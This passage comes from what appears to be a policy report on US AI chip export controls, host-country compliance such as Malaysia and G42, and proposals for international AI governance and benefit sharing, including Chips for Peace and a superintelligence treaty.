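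Factories anywhere now need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to designers that Washington has not approved or authorised. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from having their designs made abroad. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorised", so they face immediate disruption unless they are already approved.

**Penalties for governments.** The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). It may respond by restricting imports or adding names to the Entity List. Import restrictions would extend the dispute to goods unrelated to AI, which could hurt an exporter such as Malaysia more than losing some chips. But officials would have to distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that cannot detect it. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it did not yet have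 details of the Chinese customers of the country's data centres.

The department also has to process the applications. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that a policy of bargaining country by country would produce thousands of licensing decisions, more than the government could handle, and might end exports by accident. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects.

### G42 and the break with Huawei

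The clearest exchange of American chips for political alignment with the United States involves G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that China would obtain American technology through it. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

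Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board. G42 would run its software on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI. In return for access to American technology, G42 had reportedly agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations.

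G42 seems to have kept much of its side of the deal. It said in early 2024 that its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. But Lunate, another Abu Dhabi company linked to Tahnoon, reportedly took over managing the fund. A condition on one company does little to change a country's alignment if the same people can do the same business through another company.

The chips took longer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Biden administration took months to help arrange the deal, Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated waiting for licences, and the two governments never reached a wider agreement. Microsoft later said that licences from the Biden administration had let it bring the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE, and that the Trump administration had approved another 60,400 in September 2025. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself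 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much more powerful GB300s.

These terms mainly concerned allegiance and chip security. The companies' promise of responsible AI could include safety, but they did not publish the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires any particular test. The deal also did not limit how much AI the UAE could build. It gave the country more computing power in return for choosing an American supplier.

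The UAE also pledged in 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and this may have done more to win the later licences than G42's break with Huawei. Other governments might conclude that aligning with the United States would win them licences too, but few could afford to invest as much as the UAE.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025, offers a looser bargain. Its members cooperate to secure the materials, factories, energy and money that AI needs. By June 2026 fifteen countries, including Israel and Qatar, had signed its declaration, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles separately, according to *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). The essay, by Ryan Fedasiuk, who supports the group, describes a division of labour in which Gulf states provide capital and energy, Israel designs chips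 and the Philippines assembles components.

The group promises its members a share in building the AI industry. Fedasiuk expects this to bind them to the United States, because a country that builds on American chips, cloud services and models would need decades to switch. This is a reasonable strategy for keeping allies, but it has a weakness as an inducement, because Washington needs to offer a member less once that member has built on American technology.

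The group's flagship project, a semiconductor plant in Israel called Fort Foundry One, was still being planned when Fedasiuk wrote. He warns that the group could damage confidence in American leadership if its projects are not carried out, or if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

Membership has not protected countries from new American controls. Singapore signed the declaration in December 2025, and the United States put it on the list of five high-risk countries eleven months later. Israel joined in January 2026, and its chip designers are among those the November rule disrupts. Washington may have had good security reasons in both cases, but a government considering membership to get reliable access to chips would notice what happened to Singapore and Israel.

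The group's purpose is to secure supply chains and tie its members to American technology. Fedasiuk thinks some members may also cooperate on verifying the origin of online content and on teaching people about AI. These are hopes for future work, and he describes no rule that makes membership depend on safety testing or slower development.

### Whether hosts comply or hedge

Supporters of strict terms argue that such terms deny China resources it cannot quickly replace. If compute rented abroad is a quarter of China's total, as the Institute for Progress estimates, and the November rule removes half of it, China would lose an eighth of its computing power. Buying more Chinese chips would make up for only part of this loss in the short run, because Huawei and its competitors cannot yet make enough for their customers at home.

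Malaysia's first reaction supports this view. Within a week of the rule taking effect, the country's second finance minister said "We will comply," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government told data centres not to serve blacklisted companies and plans to make operators disclose their electricity use and the controlled chips they import. It has required permits for moving American AI chips through the country since July 2025. Only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating in November 2026, so many developers still need to buy chips and have reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

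Compliance also costs Malaysia little. The finance minister said that Western companies run most of the country's largest data centres, mainly for their own use. The bank CIMB calculated that, in its worst case, the rule would reduce growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, when the economy was growing by about 5%. Malaysia's response is good evidence that a dependent country will accept a small loss to keep its access, but much weaker evidence that such a country would limit its own AI development for the same reward.

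Conditions may also be easier to promise than to enforce. A Malaysian analyst explains in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers, and that those providing only the building and electricity may not know who uses the computers. Malaysia's government does not expect to bring its data centre bill to parliament until 2027, while the American deadline falls in February.

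Critics reply that strict terms encourage hosts to reduce their dependence on the United States. A host can do this by buying from Chinese suppliers, accepting investment from both countries or spreading its orders among several chip companies. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export law. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would use 3,000 of the chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. The incident shows that Malaysia was interested in an alternative and that American pressure could still make it hesitate.

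Hedging through investment is harder to prevent. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved about RM60 billion of American investment and RM38 billion from China, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A government that gains so much from both countries will try to avoid choosing between them. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect more American customers for Malaysia's data centres in the short term, though one thinks cloud companies may also start buying from more than one chip supplier. This would weaken Washington's leverage only if they bought Chinese chips, since the United States controls AMD's exports too.

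The argument from denial looks stronger for the next few years because China has few chips to spare for other countries. The hedging argument could become stronger as Chinese production grows, and inconsistent US policy also supports it. In less than two years the United States announced caps, abandoned them and then introduced licences with a different list of countries. Data centres last much longer than that, so investors may prefer a weaker chip whose supply seems more predictable. Steady terms would probably cause less hedging than equally strict terms that keep changing.

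Denial may also speed up China's switch to domestic chips. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, due in 2027, mainly on Huawei's chips. Losing rented American compute would give other Chinese developers a reason to do the same.

The United States has also asked host countries for much less than its leverage allows, and has so far used that leverage to keep China out. Licensing officials already ask who a Malaysian data centre's customers are. They could also ask whether those customers test their most capable models before release, and approve chips faster for data centres that require it. Operators would have to collect the answers, and somebody would have to check them.

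## Proposals to share AI's benefits in return for restraint

American chip deals have so far required partner countries to keep chips away from China, but not to test AI more carefully. Several proposals would add that condition. They would give countries that accept safety rules a share of AI's gains, such as compute, models or revenue. Some would also cut off access to chips or export markets for countries that refuse.

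### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping dangerous AI out of non-members' hands.

The safety rules would cover only catastrophic risks, such as models that help someone make a pathogen or AI agents that people can no longer control. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find out who was training frontier models. If tests showed that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, each country could regulate it as it liked.

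The members that gained most from AI would fund the benefits, most of which would go to poorer members. Recipients could choose among low-cost access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Non-members could not buy advanced chips, rent large amounts of compute or obtain the weights of high-risk models (the learned numbers needed to run them). A central body would write the standards, and its experts and other members would check that each government enforced them. A government that failed to enforce them could be expelled and lose its access to frontier chips and models.

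Most recipients have no frontier developers, so they would give up little by agreeing to regulate them. The payments would therefore persuade many countries to join and leave careless companies with fewer places to move to, but they would not slow the leading developers. Those developers are based mainly in the paying countries, and only their own governments' first commitment would restrain them. O'Keefe concedes that governments may be lenient with national champions and may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than private ones.

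He leaves open whether China could join. The club's power to exclude depends on its control of the chip supply, and he estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. He warned that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the club unless China became a member. Chinese suppliers have since taken over much of their home market, so exclusion is now a weaker threat.

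A coalition without China could also look like containment. O'Keefe writes that the club might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Communist bloc during the Cold War. Beijing would have good reason to see the club as containment if it began with the existing chip controls. The most convincing answer would be to offer China membership on the same terms as everyone else, but Washington would then have to sell chips to China if China complied.

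### What Atoms for Peace gave away

O'Keefe took the name from Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower offered other countries the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy under international supervision. The IAEA followed in 1957, and the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries.

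The early recipients had to promise to use what they received only for peaceful purposes, but they did not have to renounce nuclear weapons. India made this promise to obtain a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States, then used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the exchange more explicit. Stafford and Trager recount that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but it offered little to countries that had none. Those countries objected, including several that American intelligence had thought could build a bomb within a decade. The version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 guaranteed them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Even so, the United States kept sharing technology with some countries outside the treaty,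 and most major suppliers began to insist on non-proliferation commitments only after India's nuclear test.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had mixed results. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have them. But some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb. One of these studies also finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither finding establishes causation, because a government that wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, and one that doesn't gives up little by signing.

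India's nuclear test showed a problem that still applies to Chips for Peace. Suppliers could stop sending fuel, but they could not take back what Indian scientists had learned. O'Keefe also suggests training as a benefit, and a country expelled from his club would keep its trained engineers. He says that sharing must be "robust" to defection, meaning that a country that breaks the agreement should not get to keep compute or model weights. He leaves the design of such benefits to future work.

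### Compute, model access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares the goods that such a club could offer. It does not rank them, but its comparison suggests the following order for a poorer country with few AI engineers.

| Good | Usefulness to the recipient | Ease of withdrawal | Help to a rival AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
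| Money | Highest | Middle: future payments can stop | Middle: it can buy chips or hire engineers |
| Model access | Middle | Highest if the supplier runs the model, none if the recipient downloads it | Lowest if the supplier runs the model |
| Compute | Lowest | High if rented, low if shipped as chips | Highest |

Money is the most useful benefit to share because the recipient can spend it on whatever it lacks, which may be electricity or internet access. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. Compute is of little use without engineers and data. A richer country with its own AI companies would probably prefer compute to model access, since it can use compute to build its own models.

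Model access suits a sender best if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, because the supplier can then limit what users do and close their accounts after a breach. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Even a supplier-run model could help a rival's AI programme a little, since the rival's engineers could use it to write software for their own AI.

The benefit must also be something the recipient would not get anyway. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices were falling fast, and companies were already giving away capable models. A government that expects cheap access within two years has little reason to accept lasting restrictions in return for a discount today.

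The leading states may also fail to share what they promise. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. The US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Dennis and colleagues expect governments to be least willing to share AI when it matters most strategically, which is also when a state seeking restraint from others would most need something to offer.

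A promise to share AI's benefits might be easier to get before anyone knows who will win the race. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of earning 1,000 and pledges a tenth of it. The pledge costs the company 5 on average when it signs, but 100 if it wins, which would give it a strong reason to escape the pledge. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors.

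Recipients have their own reason to refuse, since they could come to depend on the supplier. A country might move its hospitals and tax offices onto a donated model and let its own software decay. If the supplier then withdrew the model, the country could be worse off than if it had never accepted. The supplier's ability to withdraw access makes it a good inducement, but also makes it risky to depend on. A year's notice before any withdrawal would reassure the recipient, but it would also let a country that broke the agreement keep the benefit for another year. Dennis and colleagues add that a supplier might forbid recipients to develop competing models or require them to use its cloud services.

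Sharing could also speed up the race. Donated compute helps more developers reach the frontier, where each may cut testing to keep up with the others. Research that makes AI cheaper to run for poor users may also make it cheaper to develop. On the other hand, a state that expects a share of the winner's gains has less to fear from losing. But a leader may not keep a promise to share money once it is far ahead, so Stafford and Trager propose sharing knowledge instead.

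### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival out of the race

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states race towards a breakthrough that benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. One state starts with more discoveries than the other. In each period, each state decides whether to pay 1 for research. Research may produce a discovery, which may be the breakthrough, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery is worth half as much to a state if the other state also has it.

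The states can make a deal in which the lagging state stops all research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between the states stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the lagging state does any research, the deal ends permanently and they go back to competing. The leader does not have to share the breakthrough itself.

In one of the draft's calculations, a discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a state that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state if both have it. If the leader has ten discoveries and the other state has eight of them, the leader earns 5.4 a period and the other state earns 3.6. When the leader makes its eleventh discovery, it can share or keep everything.

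| After the eleventh discovery | Leader earns | State behind earns |
|---|---|---|
| Leader shares an older discovery | 5.85 | 4.05 |
| Leader shares nothing | 6.3 | 3.6 |

Sharing lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 a period. In return, the leader no longer risks losing the race, which in this calculation raises the winner's payoff by 1 a period and lowers the loser's by 4. The leader also avoids accidents caused by its rival's research, which would lower its payoff by an average of 0.25 a period. The trailing state saves the 1 it would have spent on research, avoids the same accidents and keeps receiving discoveries, but gives up its chance of winning.

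With these numbers, the deal holds only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the state behind has such a good chance of overtaking that it prefers to race. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". The effect appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the state behind would keep researching however far back it was. If they are worth less, a state far enough behind gives up the race even without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no deal is possible at any gap.

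Higher stakes can make this kind of deal easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing in their model from 4 to 1, the leader had too little to fear from a race and would not share, whatever the size of its lead. A leader that shares does so to protect a prize it keeps. When a sender instead pays both states to hold back, higher stakes make a deal harder, because the payment must compete with the prize for winning.

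The deal can sometimes survive without inspection. If the lagging state can do research in secret, it may still decide not to when the breakthrough is probably far off or when an accident would do serious harm and expose the research. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two states can agree that it will share one at fixed intervals. But an honest leader might, through bad luck, have no discovery to share when one is due. Its rival could not tell this from cheating and would end the deal.

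Cash also works in some versions of the model, including some where sharing knowledge does not. It fails when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far away, because the gap then widens fast. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant.

The model supports restraining the second-placed state, not slowing AI down, because the leader continues its research until it reaches the breakthrough. In the model, the breakthrough is a gain for the winner, with no risk that the winner loses control of it. A leader freed from competition might test more carefully, but nothing in the deal requires this. China would have to accept second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. Washington would have to make companies hand over research they regard as their main asset. Real discoveries also do not come in equal units. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead share all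 its research up to a certain date.

### Certifying countries and limiting their trade

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and their co-authors rely more on exclusion in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to show that its government oversees AI developers to an international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods from uncertified ones if AI was used to make them. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries, and the organization could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

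This design leaves inspection of companies to national regulators, as aviation does. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from a country whose supervision is poor. The benefit is mainly keeping existing trade, so for a country that already exports, the proposal works more like a threat than a reward. The proposal needs no fund, but importers in certified countries bear part of the cost when they lose suppliers.

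Whether the threat of exclusion works depends on how many countries have joined. Suppose a country gains 6 a year from lax AI rules and earns 10 a year by exporting goods made with AI. It will stay out if certified countries buy 40% of those goods, because exclusion costs it only 4, but it will join if they buy 70%, because exclusion then costs it 7. Each new member raises the cost of staying out. The first members therefore have the hardest task, because they give up trade before their market is large enough to persuade others to join.

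The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car or a drug whether a company used an uncertified model to design it. As AI spreads, nearly every product will have some AI in its supply chain, so the rule could become a general trade embargo. Governments could begin with AI services and models, which are easier to identify, but many countries sell few of these abroad and would lose little. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its armed forces took more risks.

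### An agreement led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out a draft treaty to stop the race towards superintelligence rather than regulate it. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the treaty would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone.

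The proposal would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Members would have 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster of 16 could reach 10²² calculations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

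The treaty would also ban research into better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model at today's cap with about 4% of the computing.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Purchases presumed approved, larger clusters monitored | Purchases presumed refused |
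| Chip-making equipment | Only if the United States and China both approve | Purchases presumed refused |
| Other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology | No restriction | Only with the coalition's permission |
| Renting compute in member countries | Allowed for approved uses | Allowed for approved uses, but members could ban it |
| Work towards superintelligence | Extra monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions, with force as a last resort | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |

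The third row covers much more than AI, because cars and phones also use such chips. The force in the last row could mean sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger clusters and its chip-making equipment. It would therefore keep almost none of the treaty's hardware benefits, as a state offering an inducement would want. But a government leaving in order to race would be unlikely to surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For extra security, they suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres to let either country permanently shut down the other's chips.

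Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a positive incentive to join their proposed treaty. It is one for countries that have few chips and expect to be refused more. Countries that already own data centres would receive only permission to keep using them under inspection, so by Baldwin's measure the treaty is a threat to them. Neither group would receive money or a guaranteed share of AI's gains, although Scher and colleagues say members could encourage others to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure.

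The United States and China would each accept limits because the other did, without payment from either side, and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a third might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want all other countries to join, under pressure if necessary. They acknowledge that governments were not worried enough to agree to any of this, and Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow American development suggests that the American government still isn't.

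With China as a founder, the treaty would not look like containment of China, but other countries might see it as a cartel of two. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. Together they could amend the treaty, while other members could only make recommendations. An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence. India or France might reasonably object to giving up frontier AI under rules that its two largest competitors could change without it.

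### What middle powers could do first

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and three co-authors, proposes that other countries start a coalition without the United States and China. Members would agree not to build superintelligence and would restrict trade with countries that did not join. As the coalition grew, staying out would become more damaging, eventually even for the two superpowers. Co-author Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

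Some middle powers control goods that both superpowers need. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, and O'Keefe notes that Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom own important technology or supply key inputs for AI chips. If these countries jointly refused to export them, American and Chinese computing power would grow more slowly. However, existing data centres would keep running, and a superpower that expected a long embargo would start building replacements for the embargoed goods.

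The United States could also retaliate. Japan and South Korea depend on it for protection, and Dutch lithography machines contain American parts. These countries have restricted exports to China partly because the United States asked them to, so those restrictions are poor evidence that they would impose an embargo on the United States itself. A coalition would be more believable if it began with measures its members could sustain for years.

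One such measure would be to set conditions on access to their own markets. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever they are based. A company can meet this condition without its government's agreement, and the European market is large enough to make compliance worthwhile. But the law applies only to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer could still train a more dangerous one and use it only at home, or sell it to its own country's armed forces.
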